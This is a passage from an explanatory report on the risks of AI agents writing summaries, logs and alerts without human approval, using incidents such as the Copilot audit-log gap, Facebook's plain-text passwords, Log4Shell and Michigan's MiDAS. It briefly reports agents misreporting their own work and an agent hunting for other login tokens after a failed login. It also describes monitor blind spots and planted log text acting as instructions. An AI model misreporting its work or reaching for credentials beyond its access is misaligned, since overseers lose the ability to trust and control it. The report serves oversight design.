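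The BBC could recognise the error because it knew what it had published, while phone users saw only a line of text under a name they trusted. A company can get a similar check by sending each summary to whoever wrote the original report. The night technician would see at once that the manufacturer had not diagnosed anything.

A summary can also expose information that its source was supposed to protect. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that on 21 January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that let its Copilot assistant summarise emails labelled confidential, despite rules meant to prevent this. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. Microsoft told Windows Report (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite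 DLP Policies*) that the bug affected emails in users' own Drafts and Sent Items folders, but that it gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

If that is right, Copilot ignored a label but did not show the emails to the wrong people. The risk is greater when an agent reads with one set of permissions and posts to a group that has different permissions. An agent that can open personnel files might explain in a team channel that a repair is late because a named technician is on sick leave. The summary stays inside the company, but most of its readers aren't allowed to open the file it came from.

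### What each remedy catches

| Remedy | Omission | Overstatement | Wrong attribution | Changed certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the source | Rarely, since a missing sentence has no link | If the reader opens the link | If the reader opens the link | If the reader opens the link |
| Quoted figures | No | If a figure contradicts the claim | If the figure comes with its origin | No |
| Fixed fields | If someone planned a field for the missing fact | With a field for current status | With a field for who made the claim | With a field for "suspected" or "confirmed" |
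| Spot checks | If the checker starts from the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the studies above measured how much links, quoted figures or fixed fields help, so these entries are inferred from how each remedy works. Links take almost no effort to add, but they help only if readers open them, and people read summaries to avoid opening the source.

Quoting figures guards against invented numbers but not against real ones used in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers reported for the wrong experiment. In the disk summary, "16 read errors" is accurate but doesn't include the 4 that came later. Each figure should therefore include the time and the name of the disk, so that readers can see what it covers.

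Fixed fields are the best protection against foreseeable omissions, because an empty field is visible. Fields for current status, cause, source of the diagnosis and condition of the other copy would have covered every fact that the agent lost or changed in the disk summary. But if the agent fills in the fields, it can still overstate certainty by writing "confirmed", as it did by writing "traced". Where possible, software should copy severity and certainty from what the technician entered.

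Spot checks can catch all four errors, but only in the summaries that someone checks. The checker should choose incidents from the original reports, because a summary that omits a serious fault looks routine and may be skipped. Specific questions also help the checker. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists several, such as whether the summary presents a tentative claim as definite or drops words like "may" and "suggests".

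A model can do some of this checking. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), leading models often accepted overstated claims as fully supported, but detailed instructions seem to improve the results. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports, it found 60% of them. A detector that used the same model with checks based on known types of error found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of the gain may come from the detector and the human annotators using similar definitions.

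To detect omissions, Lin and colleagues trained a model on past summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include. Their system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and uses a language model to check whether the new summary covers them, which costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. Like an agent trained on old alerts, this kind of system can repeat people's past mistakes. It would probably not flag a summary that left out disk 9 if engineers had never mentioned overdue integrity checks in past summaries.

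Software can check claims about coverage without using a model. It can count the files whose contents appear in the results of an agent's tool calls and add a line such as "read from 37 of 42 logs" to the summary. That line would have revealed every incomplete review that Smyth and colleagues counted. It would not reveal shallow reading, however. In 18% of the runs where the agent read from every file, it read less than half of the lines.

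## Letting a system write to logs

An agent may also write the logs that people and other agents later summarise. A single log entry is usually the safest of the three outputs, because it changes nothing else and nobody reads most entries, so most wrong ones do no harm. Few companies could afford to have a person approve thousands of entries a night.

An error in a record that nobody reads can last for months. The agent also controls only some of the steps in adding an entry.

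| Step | Who or what usually decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the content | The agent | The entry contains a password, or leaves out the fault |
| Labelling the severity | The agent or a fixed rule | A real fault goes in as routine |
| Choosing the destination | Whoever set up the logging | Too many people can read the store |
| Processing the text | The logging software | The software acts on the text instead of just storing it |
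| Setting the retention period | A storage rule, sometimes based on severity | Evidence disappears too early, or a secret stays too long |
| Reading the entry later | An investigator, a program or another agent | The reader trusts a false entry or doesn't notice a missing one |

A person approving each log entry would see its text and perhaps its label, but usually not who can read the stored logs, what the logging software does with the text, or when the entry expires.

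### Passwords in Facebook's logs

In January 2019, Facebook (now Meta) found the passwords of tens of millions of European users stored in plain text in its internal logs. The company normally scrambles passwords so that no employee can read them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), which supervises Meta under EU privacy law, traced how the passwords got into the logs.

Facebook filtered passwords out of data before logging it. The server for Facebook Lite, a lightweight version of the app, had no filter because its data was supposed to pass through a second server that had one. After code changes in November and December 2018, the Lite server began logging data directly, including unfiltered passwords. No AI agent was involved, and each log write was ordinary.

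Facebook decided that this was not a personal data breach and found no evidence that anyone had misused the passwords. The commission disagreed, ruling that letting employees read the passwords was unauthorised disclosure, even though nobody outside the company had access. It fined Meta €91 million, including €75 million for inadequate security. A log write can therefore do serious harm even if the data never leaves the organisation.

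The other €16 million was for reporting the problem late and failing to document it. Facebook told the regulator 49 days after finding the larger set of passwords, when the rule allows 72 hours. It had written no formal assessment of either incident because it had classified both as "not a breach". An agent that logs only the events it considers important will likewise leave no record of an event it wrongly considers unimportant.

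The passwords in the Lite logs went unnoticed for weeks or a few months, but the journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2019), that some of Facebook's plain-text passwords dated back to 2012. According to Cyber Security Hub's *Incident Of The Week*, Krebs's anonymous source said that more than 20,000 employees could search the passwords and that about 2,000 engineers had made some 9 million queries for data that contained them. That averages about 4,500 queries per engineer, so most were probably routine or automated searches for something else.

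Facebook also had trouble working out how many users the problem affected. Its announcement, *Keeping Passwords Secure* (Canahuati, 2019), first estimated tens of thousands of Instagram users. Four weeks later, after staff found more logs, the company raised the estimate to millions.

An agent could easily make the same mistake, because it often sees secrets while it works. In one incident Anthropic recorded internally, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent that could not log in to a service began searching configuration files for other tokens. An agent in that position might well explain the failure in a log entry that includes the token it tried.

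Filters are less reliable for free-text log entries. Facebook's filter looked for specified data in known data structures, such as a field that always holds a password, but an agent that writes free text can put a password in the middle of a sentence. Restricting the agent's entries to fixed fields, such as the disk number, event type and error count, leaves much less room for a secret. Keeping passwords out of the text the agent is given is safer still.

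### When logging software acts on the text

A log entry is supposed to be inert, but software has to process the text before storing it. Log4j, a free component that programmers build into Java software to write logs, had a serious flaw in this step. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, traces the flaw to a feature that the project's volunteers accepted in 2013. The feature made Log4j treat certain text in a message as a reference to look up, sometimes on another computer. An attacker who got such text into a log message could make the program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

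Getting text into a log is often easy, since many programs record what strangers type into them. Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j that attackers could exploit through logged text, received 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It had existed for eight years before an engineer at Alibaba reported it in November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and five days later the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second, some of them from researchers looking for vulnerable systems.

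Log4Shell did less damage than many experts had predicted. When the board published its review in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It also warned that many organisations didn't collect data on exploitation, so nobody had a reliable total. The clean-up still took a lot of work. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on it, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

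The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025, roughly 40 million, were of vulnerable versions. The old versions have clearly not disappeared, but downloads are a poor measure of how many running systems are at risk, because automated tools can download the same component many times.

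With a flaw like Log4Shell, even an accurate log entry written for a legitimate purpose can cause harm. An agent could trigger the flaw by copying a suspicious login name into a log, and a person who approved the entry would probably see only an odd name. The remedies are to update the logging software and make it treat every message as plain data. An AI agent that later reads the log may also treat text that someone planted there as instructions.

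### Missing entries

A log that records no faults may mean that nothing went wrong, that the agent ignored a fault or that logging stopped. The reader can't tell which from the log alone.

Microsoft had a large gap of this kind in September 2024, when a fix for one bug in its log collection triggered another in its monitoring agents (ordinary programs, not AI agents). Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that the problem began on 2 September and that Microsoft detected it on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce even a partial workaround. Some of the data was permanently lost, including sign-in records and security alerts. Microsoft said it had told every affected customer, but a security researcher quoted by Cybersecurity Dive knew of two that had lost data and not heard from the company.

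Gaps like this matter because a log that seems useless for months can become the best evidence of an attack. In 2023, US officials discovered a break-in at Microsoft's email service by reviewing their logs. The attackers had stolen more than 60,000 emails from the State Department.

A smaller gap in a log can be harder to spot. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published by the security company Pistachio in August 2025, describes a fault in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. An audit log records who opened or changed what. Zack Korman, who works at Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the log. He noticed this by chance in July while testing a product, and could then reproduce it by wording his request a certain way.

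Pistachio calls the log "empty", but other accounts suggest that part of the entry was there. *AI assistant* (heise online) describes an empty log entry, and *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. The log therefore probably showed that someone had used Copilot, but not which file it had read. Either way, an investigator who searched for a confidential file's name to find out who had opened it would miss the event.

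Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros made a similar request after the fix and found the file details in the record. Another researcher had described the fault at a security conference in August 2024, so it was at least a year old by the time it was fixed. Korman says Microsoft told him it did not plan to tell customers. His claim that any company using Copilot "probably" has a wrong log is less certain, because none of these accounts shows how often ordinary requests caused the fault.

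Counting entries catches some gaps. If a disk check runs every 30 minutes and logs every result, even an uneventful day should produce 48 entries, so a day with 31 needs an explanation. But a count would probably have missed the Copilot fault, because the entry seems to have existed with only the file's name missing.

A better test is to do something that should leave an entry and then look for it. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) did this with Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of actions the log should record. Four kinds of action were missing from the log, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off the logging of its conversations.

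Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two of them were missing again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells security monitoring, so it benefits when customers worry about their logs, but it published enough detail for others to repeat the test. One successful test doesn't show that a log will still be complete next month.

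### Severity labels and retention

An accurate and complete log entry can still be hard to find if it has the wrong severity label. Suppose a company keeps informational entries for 30 days and warnings for a year. An agent sees a disk's read errors rise slowly and labels each reading "informational". The disk fails on day 45, and an engineer who searches for warnings about it finds none. Even if the engineer also searches the informational entries, those from the first 15 days, which showed when the trouble began, have already been deleted.

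If the agent does this for every disk of one model, the company will conclude that those disks fail without warning. Someone may then reasonably stop checking the disks' error counters, since the checks never seem to help.

Under the retention rule, a wrong severity label means lost evidence, so the company could change how it sets labels or how long it keeps entries. A fixed rule can set the severity from the disk reading, leaving the agent to add a comment. The company can also set retention by type of event and keep every disk error for a year, whatever its label. This takes only a little more storage because disk errors are rare.

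Retention periods should also reflect how long errors stay hidden. After the 2023 email break-in, Microsoft raised the default retention for its audit logs from 90 days to 180. It also keeps audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days under its pay-as-you-go plan. Bajaj's review of AI incidents found that problems often went undiscovered for weeks or months, so 180 days will be enough for many errors but not all. If an agent began mislabelling events in January, the mistake could go unnoticed until August, when the first mislabelled entries would already have expired.

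Keeping every log forever is also risky, because a longer retention period gives more people time to find a secret. The old passwords in Facebook's logs were dangerous because the logs still existed. A company can keep disk readings for years at little risk, but it should delete free text from an agent sooner unless it has checked the text for secrets.

### Correcting an entry in an append-only record

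In an append-only record, a writer can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Someone who finds a mistake adds a second entry that refers to the first:

> 02:15 Disk 7 is healthy after the cable was reseated.
>
> 09:05 Correction to the 02:15 entry: disk 7 logged 4 new read errors at 03:40 and is not healthy.

This arrangement works well for an agent because the agent can't hide an earlier mistake, whether by accident or because it misread an instruction. An investigator can see what the night staff would have read at 02:15, and can also count the agent's mistakes. If the agent could overwrite its entries, the log might look perfect even if half the disk diagnoses had been wrong at first.

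A correction to a log entry helps only readers who see it. Someone who searches for "disk 7 healthy" may find the original, mistaken entry and stop, so the search tool should show corrections next to the entries they correct. A technician who read the original entry and went home has no reason to look again. If the error matters, the company has to send the correction to the people who relied on the entry, which makes the correction an alert as well as a log entry.

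Correcting a log entry can't undo a leak. If a system writes a password to an append-only log, adding a later note to ignore it leaves the password visible and draws attention to it. The company has to break its append-only rule to remove the entry, then change the password because someone may already have copied it. Changing the password makes the leaked one useless, but the company has no equivalent fix for a patient's diagnosis or an employee's home address. The usual argument that someone can correct a bad log entry therefore applies to false statements that nobody has used yet, but not to true information that should never have been logged.

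### Who wrote the record

Append-only storage protects a log entry from later changes but doesn't ensure that the entry is true. The entry's accuracy depends partly on whether the agent reported its own work or the surrounding software recorded what the agent did.

Suppose the agent writes, "Checked disk 7, no errors." The application that runs the agent's tool calls can separately record that the agent requested the disk's error counter at 02:14 and received the value 16. With both records, an investigator can see what the agent reported and what data it had received.

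| Question | Software's record | Agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the counter? | Yes, if the software logs every tool call | Contains only a claim |
| What value did it receive? | 16, if the software also saves results | Contains only a claim |
| Why did it call the disk healthy? | Usually no answer | Gives a reason, which may not be the real one |
| Was the disk healthy? | Saved readings help a person decide | Contains only an opinion |

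Agents often misreport their own work, so an agent's log entry shouldn't be the only proof that a check took place. The software's record is evidence of what the agent did. The agent's entry is still useful when an investigator wants to know what the staff believed, because it shows what the agent reported.

Anthropic follows a similar principle in Claude Code's auto mode by withholding the agent's own messages from the classifier, because the agent could otherwise persuade it that a bad action was safe. But the classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, so it can't always trace where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the job's number came from a search or the agent made it up. A log that stores tool calls without their results has the same weakness. Saving the results fixes this but may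 copy secrets into the log, so the filter has to cover the results too.

Records written by software can also be wrong. Microsoft's system, not the Copilot model, was supposed to log each file Copilot read, yet the wording of a request could affect what was logged. A log is independent of an agent only if nothing the agent or its user says can change what the software writes. Someone has to test this, as Datadog did, because the real log may be less complete than the documented one.

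The timing of a record also matters. The Irish commission explained that the duty to document a breach lets a regulator see how a company understood the problem when it found it, and prevents the company from inventing a justification later. An agent that writes its account at the end of a shift could also produce a tidy explanation for decisions it made hours earlier. Software can log each step as it happens, with a timestamp the agent can't set.

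Good records can create legal risk because they may not stay inside the company. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's warning that if records show Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files. An agent's logged guess about who caused a fault could also be disclosed in a lawsuit. This is a reason for agents to log readings and actions instead of speculation, but a poor reason to keep no logs.

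### Adding to a log and switching it off

Permission to write to a log should not include permission to delete entries, change the retention period or turn off logging. An organisation that approves a whole "logging" tool could grant all of these permissions at once. An agent told to free up disk space might then delete last month's logs because they are large and appear unused.

By default, auto mode blocks the agent from disabling logging. This is one of a group of rules against actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend, such as changing the agent's own permissions. The published description of that group doesn't include deleting old logs. A separate rule against irreversible loss might cover it, but an organisation that depends on its logs should write an explicit rule against deleting them. It should also deny the agent permission to delete them in the logging system itself,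 because the classifier sometimes misses dangerous actions.

The software should record any change to the logging settings somewhere the agent can't write. Until Microsoft fixed the flaw, a person with permission to edit a Copilot Studio agent could remove its login requirement, turn off its conversation logging and publish the new version without any of this appearing in the audit log. An outsider could then have extracted data through the agent, and the security team would have had no record of the conversation or of who had changed the agent.

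## When people or programs act on a flag

A company can stop an agent from deleting logs, but rules about the agent's tools don't cover what other people and programs do with its output. A low-stakes alert can become dangerous within months even if the agent keeps sending the same kind of message to the same address. Someone may have set another program to act on the alert, its readers may have stopped checking it, or another safeguard may now depend on receiving it. An audit of the agent's tool calls would miss these changes because the agent's own behavior is the same.

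### When another program acts on the alert

Suppose an agent posts "disk 7 is failing" to a team channel, and a technician reads the message and checks the disk. A year later, another team writes a script that watches the channel, takes any disk named there out of service and copies its data to a spare. The script's author may not know that anyone had classified the alert as low-stakes.

In the earlier illustration of 10,000 drives, error counters raised about 414 false flags a year. Technicians who spend five minutes on each lose about 35 hours, whereas the script takes 414 healthy drives out of service. The company can probably cope with that over a year. But if a firmware update makes the agent misread every drive of one model, the script could remove hundreds in a night, perhaps including both drives that hold the same file. A technician would probably become suspicious after the first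 few, but the script will continue unless someone has limited how many drives it can remove.

A flag that reports no problem can also trigger a program. If a storage tool deletes the spare copy of a file whenever the log lists the main disk as healthy, a false log entry that nobody reads can cause data loss. Of the four conditions that usually make internal output low-stakes, the chance to correct it disappears first, because the tool acts within seconds.

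The flag may go to another AI agent, which could in principle question it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, found that an agent's response to false findings depended on their stated source, although the comparison between sources was not entirely clean. An agent that reads logs might similarly trust or doubt an entry because of the name attached to it, when it should check the disk instead.

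The script is safer if it reads the disk's error counter itself before it acts, and stops for approval after, say, three disks in a day. The agent can then keep sending alerts without approval.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In Michigan, flags from a computer program led directly to penalties for thousands of people. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS was a conventional computer system, not a language model, and the agency used it to handle taxes and benefits, identify fraud and set penalties.

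Many of the wrong findings came from a rule that spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The $6,000 averages out to about $460 a week, so the claimant falsely appears to have worked while claiming benefits, even though the wage figure and the arithmetic are correct.

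What followed a finding is clearest from the cases of two claimants, which Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) sets out.

| | Grant Bauserman | Teddy Broe |
|---|---|---|
| Finding against him | 3 December 2014 | 15 July 2014 |
| Amount demanded | $19,910 | More than $8,000 |
| Agency takes his tax refund | 16 June 2015 | May 2015 |
| Agency reverses the finding | 30 September 2015 | 4 November 2015 |
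| Time from finding to reversal | About 10 months | Almost 16 months |

Bauserman protested on time, but the agency took his refund while his case was still open. It later returned the money to both men. They also alleged that the agency took money from claimants' wages without proper notice or a hearing. The court had to decide only whether their lawsuit could go ahead, so it did not test those allegations at a trial.

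The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Its computer system, MiDAS, had decided more than 20,000 of them without staff involvement. The Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate for these cases. Staff had played some part in the other 28,000 or so. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases involving staff and overturned 6,872 (47.5%).

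If the 93% applies to all the fully automatic cases, the agency had found at least 25,000 wrong determinations by then, with about 13,500 cases still to review. Automatic decisions ran for 22 months before the agency stopped them, which averages more than 1,100 wrong determinations a month.

A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant had followed the rules. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging quarterly wages, so the agency reversed findings based on such averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the agency often struggled to get. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases that staff had been involved in, partly because it had often collected nothing. But even people who paid nothing had an official finding of fraud against them.

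The cases with staff involvement had about half the error rate of the automatic ones, but the rate was still very high. Staff may have caught some mistakes, or they may have handled different cases. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of these reversals, or nearly 5,000 cases. A staff member who checked a finding against the same averaged wages would have confirmed it, however carefully they worked. A human check helps much more when the person looks at different evidence, in this case the weekly pay records.

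The agency ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In February 2017 it reached an agreement in a federal lawsuit that formalised its new practices, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Three months later it was still reviewing old cases. In July 2022, nine years after MiDAS went into use, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages from the state. MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reports that the legislature then set aside $20 million for a settlement.

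### How far people defer to flags

A program acts on a flag because someone has set it up to do so, but people can start acting on flags without checking them even if no one decided that they should. An engineer who checks the first 200 "routine" labels and finds them all correct has a good reason to check fewer, and a year later may check none.

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies this problem in language models that use security tools. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag.

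Estimates of how often people follow wrong advice vary widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

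Some recent studies find much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one. The advice also led them to correct a mistake in 29 assessments, so its overall effect on accuracy was small. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the mistakes larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public and reports automation bias of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

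The 7% figure understates how often wrong advice misled people, because the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right. In both studies, people also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this order reduces over-reliance. An alert queue usually shows the agent's label first, so engineers who work through one may defer more than these experts did.

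There is also a good argument that experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that suited their work. Among the remaining studies, the evidence of bias was much weaker in those with such experts than in those that paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in. An engineer who must deal with a failed disk at 3 a.m. has a reason to look carefully. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias.

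The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. This suggests that an alert should include the disk reading next to the label, so that an engineer can compare the two at a glance.

These low figures cover only errors of commission, a limit that *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges in its own figures. They don't measure how many engineers would notice a failing disk if the agent sent no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in settings such as aviation, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. A company that doesn't know how its own staff behave should therefore assume that they will act on most flags and won't look for problems that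 weren't flagged.

### When a safeguard depends on a notice

AWS's "notify" tier lets a medium-risk action go ahead as long as an operator knows about it. Suppose this rule lets an agent restart a storage server. An operator who sees the notice might know that a colleague is copying data from that server, and could then stop the restart or warn the colleague.

When a restart requires only that someone be notified, the notice is the only oversight it receives. The notice would still count as harmless under most approval schemes, because it is an internal message that anyone can correct. If it goes to someone on holiday, or a triage agent closes it as routine, the restart goes ahead with nobody watching. In effect, the restart has moved from the notify tier to the autonomous tier without anyone changing a rule.

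A lost message does less damage when an action needs approval, because the action waits. AWS recommends a time limit for approvals, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. It describes no equivalent for a notice that never arrives. A company could have the software hold the restart until the messaging system confirms delivery. This would catch a wrong address or a broken connection but not an unread message. To catch unread messages, the company would need an operator to acknowledge each notice, which takes almost as much attention as approving the restart.

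Measures against alert fatigue can hide some of an agent's actions. If the filter that merges repeated alerts also handles notices about those actions, ten server restarts in an hour might produce only one message. When an action depends on a notice, that notice should bypass the filters and triage used for ordinary alerts.

Michigan's appeals process had a similar weakness. Claimants could protest a finding only if they knew about it. The agency sent Broe's notices to an online account that he had stopped using because he no longer received benefits. When he didn't protest, the agency acted as if he had seen the notices and chosen not to object, and it added penalties and interest. When he did appeal, it first rejected the appeal as too late.

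Even a notice that arrives may be of little use if it doesn't give reasons, because the recipient can't easily show that the accusation is wrong. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that state auditors told the agency to explain better to people why it had accused them of fraud.

### When a score counts as a decision

European courts have considered whether the maker of a score can disclaim responsibility for what others do with it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits most decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, applied this rule to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), often called the SCHUFA case.

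SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind that information. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculates scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

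The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that if a score plays such a determining role, producing it is a decision under Article 22. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a score that didn't count as a decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

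Producing such a score is therefore lawful only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must also be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Most technical alerts fall outside this ruling because they are about machines, such as a failing disk, and the GDPR protects people. An alert that an employee may be stealing could fall within it if managers almost always suspend the people it names. The court considered a score that one company sends to another and did not decide how far its reasoning extends to messages between departments. But under that reasoning, calling the output an "internal alert" doesn't determine whether the ruling applies. The company has to know how strongly recipients rely on the alert, and their reliance can grow without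 any change to the agent.

### Exemptions under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, credit and public benefits, that normally make a system high-risk and subject to extra duties. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that does only one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
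- an improvement to work that a person has already finished;
- a search for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, that doesn't replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review;
- a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like people's reliability or performance at work. An agent that records which technician closed each ticket may be doing a procedural task, but if it also flags technicians who seem careless, it is profiling them.

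The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets these exemptions narrowly. A system that files visa documents under fixed headings such as "travel itinerary" can qualify, but not if it ranks the documents, hides some of them or labels them "useful" or "less useful". By that standard, an agent that labels benefit claims "routine" or "suspicious" would probably not qualify either, even though it only adds a word to a record. A preparatory task can supply general information, such as the relevant legal rules, but not a recommendation about the case.

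The draft also covers agents that work together. If one agent logs an employee's behaviour, another summarises the log and a third recommends a warning, the company can't claim an exemption for each of them separately. The test is whether their combined output materially influences the decision. Having a person approve the result doesn't exempt the system.

The European Commission explains that, under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk can also take on the provider's duties. This might happen without any change to the software, for example if a manager starts using a maintenance summary to decide whom to dismiss.

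Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, a provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, ten days before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, so providers should check these duties against the final text. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

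The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated after the change). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that these dates are fixed and that high-risk systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

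A system like MiDAS might not be covered by the AI Act, because not all software that makes automated decisions meets the Act's definition of AI. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind.

### Listing everyone who relies on the output

Before an organisation lets an agent send an alert without approval, someone should list every person and program that receives it. For each one, the list should record what the recipient does with the alert and what it does when no alert arrives. A list for the disk alert might look like this:

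| Recipient | When an alert arrives | When no alert arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Technician on duty | Checks the disk | Assumes the disks are fine |
| Replacement script | Takes the disk out of service | Leaves the disk running |
| Summary agent | Mentions the disk | Writes "no disk problems" |
| Manager who buys spares | Orders another disk | Orders nothing |
| Team that maintains the second copy | Postpones its work | Takes the second copy offline for maintenance |

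The last column, which is the easiest to forget and often the most useful, shows that all five recipients assume the disk is healthy when no alert arrives, so one missing alert misleads all of them. The risk is most serious for the maintenance team, whose work could leave the only available copy of the data on a failing disk. That team should read the disk's status directly before it starts. The other recipients would benefit from a regular message that the disk check has run, so that they can tell a healthy disk from a broken monitor.

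Channel membership, mailing lists and read permissions for the logs will show most direct recipients. The list should also include second-hand recipients, such as readers of the morning summary, along each chain until someone checks the original reading or takes an irreversible action. Switching the alert off for a day to see who complains is a bad way to find recipients, because the people harmed by a missing alert are those who treat silence as good news, and they won't complain.

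The most serious row should determine how the organisation handles the alert, but a person doesn't always have to approve it. The check is usually better placed where the harm would occur. In this example, the replacement script needs a daily limit and the maintenance team needs its own reading, while the agent can keep sending alerts without approval.

Someone has to update the list whenever a recipient joins or starts using the alert differently. This is easy to neglect when anyone can connect a script to a shared channel. The organisation can instead give programs a separate feed and require each one to be added to the list before it gets access. People's habits are harder to track, since no permission changes when a technician stops checking disks. The owner of the list should therefore ask recipients from time to time how they use the alert.

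## Checking the system after approval is removed

A complete list of everyone who relies on an agent's output doesn't show whether the output is right. Once people stop approving it in advance, the organisation needs another way to find errors. A sensible order is to run the agent alongside the old process, grant one permission at a time, check a sample of what it closes or labels routine, plant test events, and send a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm. The organisation should decide beforehand which results would lead it to restore approval.

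Many recent public accounts come from software teams that let an agent approve code changes. A bad code change often breaks something, and the team then reverts it. A wrongly closed alert usually breaks nothing until much later, so a team that lets an agent close alerts needs stronger checks than the software teams needed.

### Running beside the old process

The first step is the silent trial already suggested for triage agents, in which the agent's decisions have no effect yet. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company ran such a trial on pull requests, which are proposed code changes. A language model labelled every request as high or low risk, but people still reviewed all of them. The team adjusted the model's instructions for about three weeks before the labels were accurate enough to show to engineers as comments,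 which they could mark as incorrect.

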